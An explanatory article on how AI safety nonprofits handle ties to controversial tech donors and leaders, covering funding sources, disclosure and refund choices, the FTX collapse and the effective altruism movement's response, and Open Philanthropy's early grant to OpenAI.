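# How AI safety organisations handle ties to controversial tech leaders

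## The ties, the audiences and the choices

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, research groups and campaigns that work to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some test AI systems for dangerous abilities or signs of deception. Others draft legislation, brief politicians, train researchers or campaign for a halt to development. Few have anything to sell, so they depend on donations, and most of the money has come from a few people who grew rich in technology. Several of those people later became liabilities, or at least controversial. Sam Bankman-Fried gave to the field before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Elon Musk gave to it early and later founded his own AI company. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about the dangers of the systems their companies build.

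An association with a controversial tech leader can be any tie an outsider could point to, such as a donation, an advisory post, a job, a signature on the same document or a place on the same side of a lawsuit. An organisation with such a tie must decide whether to keep it and what to say about it.

### Where the money and the people came from

Much of the early money came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by combining what the Centre for Effective Altruism calls "compassion and care with evidence and reason". The journalist Alex Shultz (2026) dislikes the movement but quotes that description out of fairness in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. In the 2000s and 2010s, some effective altruists concluded that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that almost nobody was paying for work on the problem. Alexander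 Berger, who runs the largest funder in the field, still defends philanthropy's role on those grounds. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that he sees it as paying for public goods until regulators are ready, and that he said of the AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

Berger's organisation is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by the small grant platform Manifund, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving for 2025 at about $409 million. Longview Philanthropy, next on the list, directed $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $35 million. Coefficient's share is roughly 72% of all the 2025 giving that Manifund lists, though the table may count some money twice. Most of Coefficient's funds come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder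 of Facebook. SFF grew out of the fortune of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, but in 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of a $63 million SFF round, so a group that moves between Coefficient and SFF may still be taking his money.

AI companies are becoming the next source of funding. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to be the second-largest AI safety funder of 2026, at about $250 million. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is more than 270 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, but the pledge covers all kinds of charity. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Olson (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*)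 expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

Staff as well as money tie AI safety to the AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, guesses that about half of those who work on AI safety work for AI companies. The companies have also brought publicity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, published in May 2023, made news partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

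### How easily a tie comes undone

The kinds of tie differ in how much work it takes to end them, and in what an outsider can still find afterwards.

| Tie | What ending it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Declining the next gift is simple; giving back an old one takes cash and the legal power to do so | Public records of the grant, and the work it paid for |
| Adviser or board member | A resignation, which can happen in a day | Decisions from the adviser's term |
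| Employer | Leaving the job | Shares in the company, friends there, sometimes a contract that limits criticism |
| Fellow signatory | Taking a name off a letter, which few readers will notice | Every copy and news story with both names |
| Ally in court | Withdrawing a brief, or filing no more of them | Arguments already on the court's record |

Donors can also end ties. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, would leave a handful of fields that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. One field it declined to enter was research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk". In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to work on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre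 AI policy, too late to help any grantee that had closed in the meantime.

Of these ties, employment has the most lasting effects. A former employee may still own shares that gain value if the company succeeds, and may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. When Habryka pressed Anthropic about such agreements in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, the company replied that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if a confidentiality clause had previously prevented it. Until then, a former employee who joined a critic of the company could have been unable to explain to colleagues why he never mentioned his old job.

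### Who is watching

Legislators and their staff want to know whose interests a witness represents. Journalists want a story that withstands checking, and one about a connection to a disgraced donor often does. Recruits, many of them young researchers with offers from AI companies, look for signs that an organisation will criticise its own backers. Other donors wonder whether they will be publicly linked to an embarrassing one. Most of the public has never heard of the organisation and will first read about it in an article about somebody else.

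A step that wins over one of these groups can put off another. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman invited readers to donate to two politicians who favour AI regulation, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. But he said that anyone who worked on federal policy, or soon might, should consider waiting to support Wiener until Nancy Pelosi, who held the seat, announced her retirement, because "backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent may hurt your career".

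Donors also disagree among themselves. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion of the Good Ventures decision that he had watched the movement become "less and less appealing to other funders" as it spread into more fields, and he thought his own strain in defending all of them was part of the same problem. Habryka replied that the strange-sounding research had drawn in Tallinn and two cryptocurrency founders, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz found that hard to believe and saw no good way to settle it. Both had spent years among the same donors, yet they disagreed about whether a cut would attract or deter those donors, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's claim to know how an audience will react.

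Company money divides legislators in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards to both parties, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections. Legislators who want safeguards gain a well-funded ally, but those who worry about regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to suit itself, may see a company paying for the rules it prefers.

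### What an organisation can do

An organisation with an awkward tie can, in rough order of strength, keep silent, disclose the tie, criticise a particular act, disavow the person, refuse or return the money, or oppose the person in public. Distancing means any step that weakens a tie or makes it less visible, including quietly removing a name from a web page or returning a cheque.

Staying silent about a tie does no immediate harm, but it lets someone else choose when to reveal the tie and how to describe it. Silence can still be right. A lawyer may insist on it while a case is open, and an organisation that knows nothing about an allegation has little to add.

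Disclosure means publishing a tie or conflict of interest before someone else reveals it. Funders in this field vary a good deal in how much they publish. Manifund makes every grant on its platform public. Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund that Habryka announced in July 2026, opened with a tentative list of funders, two of them anonymous, and the amounts they gave. By November its site no longer listed the anonymous donors or most of the amounts. The OpenAI Foundation had still not named the recipients of more than $130 million in AI grants that it had described in June as close to final. Full disclosure gives hostile readers a ready-made list of ties, and donors who value privacy may go elsewhere. It is also hard to stop, because a gap in a previously complete list attracts more attention than having no list at all.

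An organisation that wants to criticise an act while keeping the tie has to find out what happened and be ready to lose the next grant. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay about Anthropic's influence on its future grantees, warns of a selection effect that requires no threats from donors ("Nobody needs to make a phone call"). Money from the company's staff would tend to reach research that fits with Anthropic's continued operation and miss groups that think the company should stop. This is a forecast, as many of the staff cannot yet sell most of their shares, and the essay itself questions whether thousands of employees will give alike. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports disagreement over whether the money would be good for the nonprofits at all. Even if the forecast is wrong, a director who hopes for a grant next year may soften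 criticism now.

A disavowal is a public statement that a person or company does not belong to or represent the cause. It costs little money, but it prompts people to ask why it came so late. An organisation that took a leader's cheques and welcomed his praise for years will struggle to show that he was never part of the cause, and if he was, the statement is false. An honest description is an accurate account of what the leader did, good and bad, and of the organisation's ties to him. It avoids the risk of making a false claim about him but gives every audience something to dislike.

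Refusing or returning money is the choice with the most formal guidance. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, told trustees in *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) to start by assuming they will accept a donation. They should then weigh the harm from refusing it, such as lost income and fewer future gifts, against the harm from keeping it, such as lost support among the people the charity serves. The Commission warned them against acting on personal views or on outside pressure unrelated to the charity's purposes, and told them to allow enough time for facts to emerge and to check that they have the legal power to return money. Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation* explains that a charity must refuse money from an illegal source, and should probably refuse a gift that would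 undermine its independence or lead to a valid legal claim. Many AI safety organisations are American and subject to other rules, but the same reasoning applies, and the point about legal claims became pressing for everyone who had taken money from Bankman-Fried.

Refusing money is easier before it arrives. The Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund with more than a dozen donors, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds. Withdrawing support later is messier. SFF recommended a grant to the researcher John Wentworth on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it three days later, citing public statements of his that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". An earlier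 grant to him had already gone out.

The strongest step is public opposition, which means campaigning, testifying or going to court against a former ally. This makes the organisation's position clear, but the organisation loses any private influence it had and gains an opponent who can spend more on lawyers.

The strength of a choice is a poor guide to its cost. Astralis gives up money that it never had, while a group that gets half its budget from one donor could lose far more by publishing a single critical blog post.

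### Public relations or a good name

How an organisation chooses among these steps depends partly on what it thinks it is protecting. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning, drew a distinction between PR and reputation that people in the field still cite. Salamon (2021) argued in *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* that people who try to "navigate PR concerns" end up doing confused and harmful things, whereas people who guard their reputation, honour or good name mostly do not.

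Salamon's reason is that someone who guards a good name has fixed standards and wants others to know that he keeps them. Her example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who pay their debts and make sure everybody knows it. Someone who manages PR has no such standards. He tries to predict which words or actions might upset "people", above all the media, and to avoid them. That task has no limit, because each imagined reaction suggests another and adds to the fear. Saying nothing is usually safest, so the habit pulls a person towards silence. A telltale sign, she said, is that people worried about PR feel they need an outside consultant, while people worried about their honour think they can judge the matter for themselves.

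Suppose a reporter emails a small AI safety group at two in the afternoon. Former employees have accused one of the group's donors, a software founder who gave it $2 million in 2024, of misleading his investors. He denies it. The reporter asks whether the group knew about this, whether it will return the money, and whether it can reply by six.

A director who is managing PR starts by guessing who will be angry. She expects to anger readers if the group keeps the money and the founder's friends, two of whom are also donors, if it returns it. She also expects any figure she gives to become the headline. By five she has a statement saying that the group takes all such allegations seriously and does not discuss individual supporters. The next morning the newspaper prints the $2 million anyway, from a tax filing, so she revises her prediction and announces that the group is "reviewing the relationship".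 Predicting who will be angry gives her no basis for deciding when or how the review should end.

A director protecting her group's reputation starts from two rules the group published before anyone asked: it lists every gift above $5,000, and it returns money that a court finds was stolen. Her answer takes half an hour. She says that the founder gave $2 million in 2024, a fifth of that year's budget, and that the group listed the gift that spring. She adds that nobody on the staff knew of the allegations or can judge whether they are true, and that the group will return the money if a court finds it was stolen and keep it otherwise. This may read badly in print, but she will not have to retract any of it.

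The two methods are harder to tell apart in practice. Habryka described something close to Salamon's mechanism in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). By his account, Moskovitz grew more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. After that, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Such a filter would block any project that anybody might conceivably fear. But Habryka had lost funding from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz gave a different account. He said that nearly every cause he funded took some of his limited energy, and that causes he lacked conviction in took more. If so, he was applying a standard, which was to fund only work he was willing to stand behind, and it led to the same cuts.

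Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, pointed out that Salamon's post conflated several aims. People can try to have a virtue, to convince others that they have it, or simply to win approval. Bensinger read Salamon as comparing the last two, and agreed that convincing people of a particular virtue is less corrupting than chasing approval, because the virtue gives the effort some content. Being known for independence from a donor is still different from being independent. The group in the example could list every gift on time but go easy on the founder in its research, and it would keep its good reputation until somebody noticed.

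Another reader objected that honour needs an audience that cares about honour and judges with some charity, whereas PR is for dealing with opponents who will twist whatever they hear. An unfriendly editor could attack the second director's reply by quoting only the words "a fifth of that year's budget" and "keep it". Defenders of Salamon answered that integrity means keeping to a principle even when it fails to please. That is a fair reply about ethics, but it does not help a group whose purpose is to persuade legislators, and a separate comment in the discussion warned against assuming that good conduct must eventually be rewarded. Real critics tend to fall between the fair judge and the enemy. Shultz, for example, quoted the Centre for Effective Altruism in its own words in an article against effective altruism.

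A public relations practitioner in the discussion defended the profession. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations, the British professional body, defines PR as "the discipline which looks after reputation" (*Wikipedia Best Practice Guidance*, 2012), and the practitioner added that reputation results from what an organisation does as well as what it says. Good PR would therefore include telling a client to behave better. The practitioner admitted that most people use the term more narrowly, for media relations or underhand ways of shaping opinion, and had no figures on how many organisations follow the better model. Salamon was criticising PR in the narrow sense, so the two disagree less than it first appears. But the practitioner also called reputation an asset and PR the work of raising its value, and an organisation that thinks this way has a reason to drop a standard once it no longer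 helps its reputation.

Other readers noted that people have used honour to justify a great deal of violence, and that saying nothing is often excellent advice. Salamon expected her substitute, attention to one's good name, to deliver most but not all of what people want from PR. She advised treating the concept of PR like a skilled and very sleazy used-car salesman, whom one might have to deal with if there is no other way to get a car.

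## Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism helped make Sam Bankman-Fried a donor. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by taking a well-paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation from March 2023, covers what happened next, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven people.

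In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that planned to give half its profits to effective altruist causes. Its start-up money and most of its early staff came from the effective altruism movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. In spring 2019 Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers kept and traded cryptocurrency.

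FTX's charitable arm opened the Future Fund in February 2022. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher from the movement, ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. *Future Fund*, an entry in the effective altruism forum's reference pages, puts the total it gave at around $100 million, while TIME puts it at more than $160 million. Neither figure separates AI safety from the fund's other causes, but a few of the grants are public. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded to study how to make AI systems do what people intend, received $1.25 million. Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million for its work across several causes, and CEA received $13.9 million. FTX separately bought a stake in Anthropic.

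The publicity helped both Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism movement. In one FTX advertisement, Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam". When MacAskill published a book on humanity's long-term future in August 2022, Bankman-Fried hosted the dinner to celebrate it.

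### The warnings

Alameda had nearly broken up four years earlier. Colleagues who tried to introduce ordinary financial controls in early 2018 found that the firm did not know how much money it had. That April, TIME reported, four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and threatened to resign if he stayed on as chief executive. Their planning document accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused to leave, so the four resigned, and about half of the firm's 30 employees left with them.

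According to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others told MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had made himself sole owner of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. One leader wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor", and Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, recalled that he "basically took Sam's side". A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time at CEA. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019.

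MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions from TIME, citing an independent investigation then under way. Karnofsky did not respond to TIME's questions, and CEA did not explain why Bankman-Fried had left its board. Through a lawyer, Bankman-Fried declined to comment.

None of those who gave the warnings had alleged a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX's. As a former Alameda employee noted in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, people who quit before FTX existed could have no first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda. They did have information about Bankman-Fried's character, which was too little to justify calling him a thief but a good reason not to guarantee his honesty to strangers. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted to offer him an introduction to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. When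 Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of spending customers' money on Alameda's trading, his own investments, and political and charitable donations. He pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

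The Future Fund's team resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms" and apologised to grantees because the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignations in Fortune the next morning, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*.

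Late the same day, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) used *We must be very clear* to call on everyone in the movement with a public platform to condemn fraud committed in its name. He argued that people who had unknowingly benefited, and whose work might have helped to whitewash the business, had a duty to speak. He did not claim to know what FTX had done, but he thought they could stand by a condemnation of fraud whatever came out. He also gave reasons that a strict utilitarian could accept. People are good at persuading themselves that a personal gain serves everyone, so they should distrust any calculation that favours breaking the rules. A firm commitment never to commit fraud also makes others willing to cooperate. And if FTX had committed fraud, he expected the damage to outweigh the good its donations had done.

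MacAskill posted a statement in a series of tweets within about a day of Hubinger's post. He thought it more likely than not that FTX had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda, and wrote that, if so, those responsible had abandoned the movement's principles. He promised to apologise if new information cleared the company. He described his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception", and linked to passages in which he and others had argued years earlier that good ends do not justify dishonest means.

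This disavowal was conditional and left out the warnings. Readers of the forum copy soon asked what checks MacAskill had made before joining the fund and why he had offered to bring Bankman-Fried and Musk together. Former Alameda staff were already arguing in the comments on the Future Fund's letter about what leaders had known. One said the 2018 dispute was mostly about Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk and that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another blamed his "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". A claim that non-disparagement agreements had kept the staff quiet did not hold up. Two who had signed severance agreements said theirs contained no such clause, and the former employee behind the claim conceded that it probably rested on a faulty memory. About a week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*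 brought the earlier doubts to a wider audience.

The condemnations met two objections. After Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, published a leadership statement on FTX, a commenter replied that he felt "gaslit" to hear prominent effective altruists "unequivocally condemn all fraud". He had often discussed hard cases with them, such as lying to Nazi officials to protect Jews in hiding, and did not believe they held so simple a rule. Devin Kalish objected under Hubinger's post that condemning FTX no longer put funding at risk, because FTX would not be funding anyone again. Kalish suggested that a better test would be whether the movement refused Bankman-Fried's money if he made a few billion dollars some other way.

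Commenters on the same post also argued over how much the movement could have found out. David Mathers thought it would be hard to blame the people who took Bankman-Fried's donations if he had been a trader of ordinary honesty who stole in a panic to cover losses, but that they could have discovered his conduct if it had looked bad for years. Another commenter answered that Sequoia, SoftBank and BlackRock had all invested in FTX, so charities were unlikely to spot what professional investors had missed. This defence is fair for FTX's accounts but weaker for Bankman-Fried's character, because several of the movement's leaders had heard from people who had worked with him. A charity also harms its reputation by publicly praising a fraudster, while a venture fund can write off a bad investment and carry on much as before.

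### Returning the money

ARC decided within days to return its $1.25 million grant. Christiano announced on 15 November 2022 that the money belonged morally, "if not legally", to FTX's customers or creditors, and that ARC would set it aside until it was clear how to return it. He added that the choice was unusually easy for ARC because it still had most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. ARC paid the money to the bankruptcy estate in November 2023.

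Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, with one arm in Britain and another in the United States, agreed with the FTX estate to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. This was more than twenty times the sum ARC had promised to return. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) assured donors that their gifts would not go towards the settlement, because the money had come either from FTX or from an earlier donor who supported this use. Since the estate could have sued, the settlement is weaker evidence of principle than ARC's early promise.

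### What lawyers kept back

In December 2022, Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz finished in September 2023, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023, Robinson published the central finding, that there was no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud. He withheld the rest, saying that publication could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court.

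That finding is well supported. Halperin (2023), who worked on the investigation, confirmed it and pointed to Bankman-Fried's trial, where three executives who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud. But TIME had asked a broader question nine months earlier, about who had heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and what they did about it. Robinson accepted that knowledge of crime was not the only concern and said he would share lessons that were not privileged. Readers still had no official account of how the leaders had handled the warnings.

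The Charity Commission ran its own inquiry into the British arm and found that the trustees had acted "diligently" after the collapse, as Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reported, and that the charity had kept two trustees with links to FTX out of every decision about the bankruptcy. The Commission also criticised a "lack of clarity" over whether those two were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation at any given time. An organisation with a donor's staff on its board would do well to clarify their roles while relations with the donor are good.

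Leaders published fuller accounts later still. In April 2024, 17 months after the collapse, MacAskill (2024) gathered his answers and lessons in *Personal reflections on FTX*, alongside two long podcast interviews. In October 2024, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* acknowledged that the charity had made mistakes that hurt the community. It attributed the slow communication partly to new chief executives having too many other urgent duties, and partly to the difficulty of separating mistakes from reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

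### How the movement's members judged it

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* provides the earliest sizeable measurement of the community's response to FTX's collapse. In December 2022, 1,312 people answered questions about FTX, most of them in an extra section of the movement's regular survey. CEA helped add the questions, although it was one of the organisations respondents were asked to rate.

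Among respondents, 47% agreed that "the EA community has responded well to the FTX crisis so far", 21% disagreed, and about a third took neither side. However, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. The crisis had given them concerns about its central organisations, 58% said, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. In addition, 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

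Respondents who prioritised long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned than those who prioritised global poverty, and more likely to think the community had responded well. The views of AI safety supporters may therefore be a poor guide to how other people saw the affair.

Respondents rated their satisfaction about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. Comparing separate groups gives a smaller drop. *EA Survey 2022* gives an average of 7.26 for 2020 and 6.95 for those who answered after the collapse in 2022. Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities found that, among 951 people who gave both before and after ratings, satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. One commenter thought half a point was a lot, since people who rate a community three out of ten tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys.

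The December 2022 survey also came early, three months before TIME's investigation, and one reader of Rethink Priorities' results expected the same questions to produce worse answers in March. The researchers hoped to ask again within two or three months, but the follow-up took a year. Between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, 398 people answered it. Of these, 46% at least somewhat agreed that they wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 26% disagreed. On whether effective altruism "currently has a vacuum of leadership", 41% agreed and 22% disagreed. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly lower than a year before.

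In the same follow-up, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Only 13% of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction named FTX as a very important one. The researchers recruited by emailing earlier respondents and posting a notice on the movement's forum, so they would have missed many of the people who had left in disgust.

### What everyone else noticed

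In June 2023, Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, gathered evidence from outside the movement in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023). He drew on surveys of American adults and university students, along with reports from student organisers and fundraisers, and concluded that the collapse had not had much effect on sentiment overall.

Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, asking what they thought effective altruism meant and where and when they had first heard of it. West originally reported in the summary that 18 respondents, 1.1% of the total, had referred to FTX or Bankman-Fried. But most of the students had never heard of effective altruism, so they could hardly have connected it with him. A commenter suggested comparing the figure with the 233 who had heard of it. West found that only 13 of the 18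 belonged to that group and corrected the share to 5.6%.

Even the 5.6% figure is a poor measure of the damage. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that a student who had heard of effective altruism years earlier could define it correctly and think worse of it because of FTX, yet not mention FTX in either answer. He suggested asking directly whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about the movement.

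Rethink Priorities compared surveys of American adults from before and after the collapse. About 99% of those who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and attitudes toward the movement may even have improved. Those who also knew of FTX had lower opinions of it, though the estimate was very uncertain.

Low public awareness of effective altruism explains much of this. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with the movement, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, Rethink Priorities' response, shows that such figures are inflated. In its own survey that October, about 16% said they had heard of effective altruism, but the share fell to 3% after checks on whether they understood the term, and to about 1% after stricter checks. Rethink Priorities found no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness since FTX's collapse.

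*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and estimated that 1–2% really knew of effective altruism, while 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried. Of those who knew of the movement, 65–70% viewed it favourably. Among those who met the stricter test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who had not. The gap does not prove that learning about FTX turned people against the movement, because some may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal.

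### A different picture from the activity data

In October 2023 an anonymous forum member published a much gloomier analysis, based on records of people's behaviour instead of surveys. It found a broad deterioration that began around the time of the collapse.

| Measure | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | Average gain of 289 a month from June 2020 | Average loss of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023 |
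| Monthly donors to EA Funds, the movement's pooled grant funds | Above the previous year in every month since 2017 | About 10% below 2022 levels at the start of 2023, about 20% below by September |
| Money given through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 total already well below that of 2021 | 23% below 2022 |
| New pledges to give a share of income through Giving What We Can | No comparable slump reported | About 70% below 2022 |
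| Active logged-in forum users | October 2022 was 143% above October 2021 | August 2023 was level with August 2022 |

These figures are consistent with West's. Most of his respondents had never heard of effective altruism, so they had no opinion of it to change. Newsletter subscribers, donors and people considering a pledge belong to the small minority who had heard of it, and they had followed the news. A scandal can drive away a movement's supporters without the public noticing. West thought FTX had affected perceptions inside the movement far more than outside it.

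The causes are less clear from the activity data, and the forum member deliberately left that question for later. FTX had lost its money as well as its reputation, so there was less to spend on attracting new subscribers. Publicity for MacAskill's book had pushed some measures unusually high in the months before the collapse, and several unrelated scandals followed in early 2023. But attendance at the movement's London conference rose, and figures from 80,000 Hours showed no large effect.

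Neither set of evidence reveals much about policymakers. A national sample of a few thousand adults will contain hardly any legislative staff, and newsletter subscriber numbers do not show whether a senator's adviser will still talk to AI safety groups. Unlike most voters, an adviser deciding whether to trust a group's draft bill might well ask who funded the group, and an opposing lobbyist would readily tell them. West had only hearsay about policymakers. He had heard that people working in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. Better evidence would come from interviews with staff in the offices that AI safety groups lobbied, or from records of meetings granted before and after November 2022. The political risk also outlived the news coverage, since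 opponents of AI safety groups could still bring up the FTX connection years later.

### Was the response late and weak?

The condemnations were timely. The Future Fund team and Hubinger both spoke out before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and four days after the filing ARC promised to return its grant. Conditional wording such as "if he lied" was right because nobody outside the company yet knew what had happened.

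The explanations were late. Michael Plant, a philosopher in the movement, commented under West's post that he would expect leaders in a crisis to take charge quickly, say what needs to change, keep people informed and then make the changes. Seven months after the collapse, he could think of no major change that anyone had proposed or made. He said leaders had stopped communicating for legal reasons that he did not understand or find particularly plausible. West agreed that some people had been slow to communicate with the public.

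Plant was probably too quick to dismiss the lawyers' advice. The bankruptcy estate wanted its money back, the Charity Commission was investigating, and a careless sentence about what people had known could have become evidence. Some Effective Ventures staff and trustees had also spoken to Mintz in confidence. These concerns were real at the time, and an organisation in the same position today would get much the same advice.

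Silence on legal advice works best when it is complete, but MacAskill had already said publicly, in November 2022, that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and might have been deceived. He could have added that former colleagues had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018, that he had continued to support Bankman-Fried, and that he would say more when the investigations ended. A lawyer might have objected even to that, since an estate trying to recover a gift may ask what the recipient had reason to suspect. In that case, it would have been safer to say less about having been deceived. Four months later, TIME published the warnings alongside his tweets, and MacAskill, by then bound by the investigation, declined to answer.

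## Sam Altman and OpenAI, from grant recipient to opponent

Unlike Bankman-Fried, who gave money to the AI safety field, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began by taking money from it. In March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board.

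### The grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the decision. Open Philanthropy thought that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing the risks. A funder close to OpenAI could encourage safety research, make it more respectable and get to know leading researchers. Open Philanthropy therefore expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, and he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied with this larger proposal.

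The page ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Critics have quoted the two-sentence disclosure ever since. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such details by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website because, as its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains, some seemed to intrude on the privacy of staff and grantees. The OpenAI disclosure, which stayed up, was candid about the ties but did not explain how Open Philanthropy had kept them from influencing the decision.

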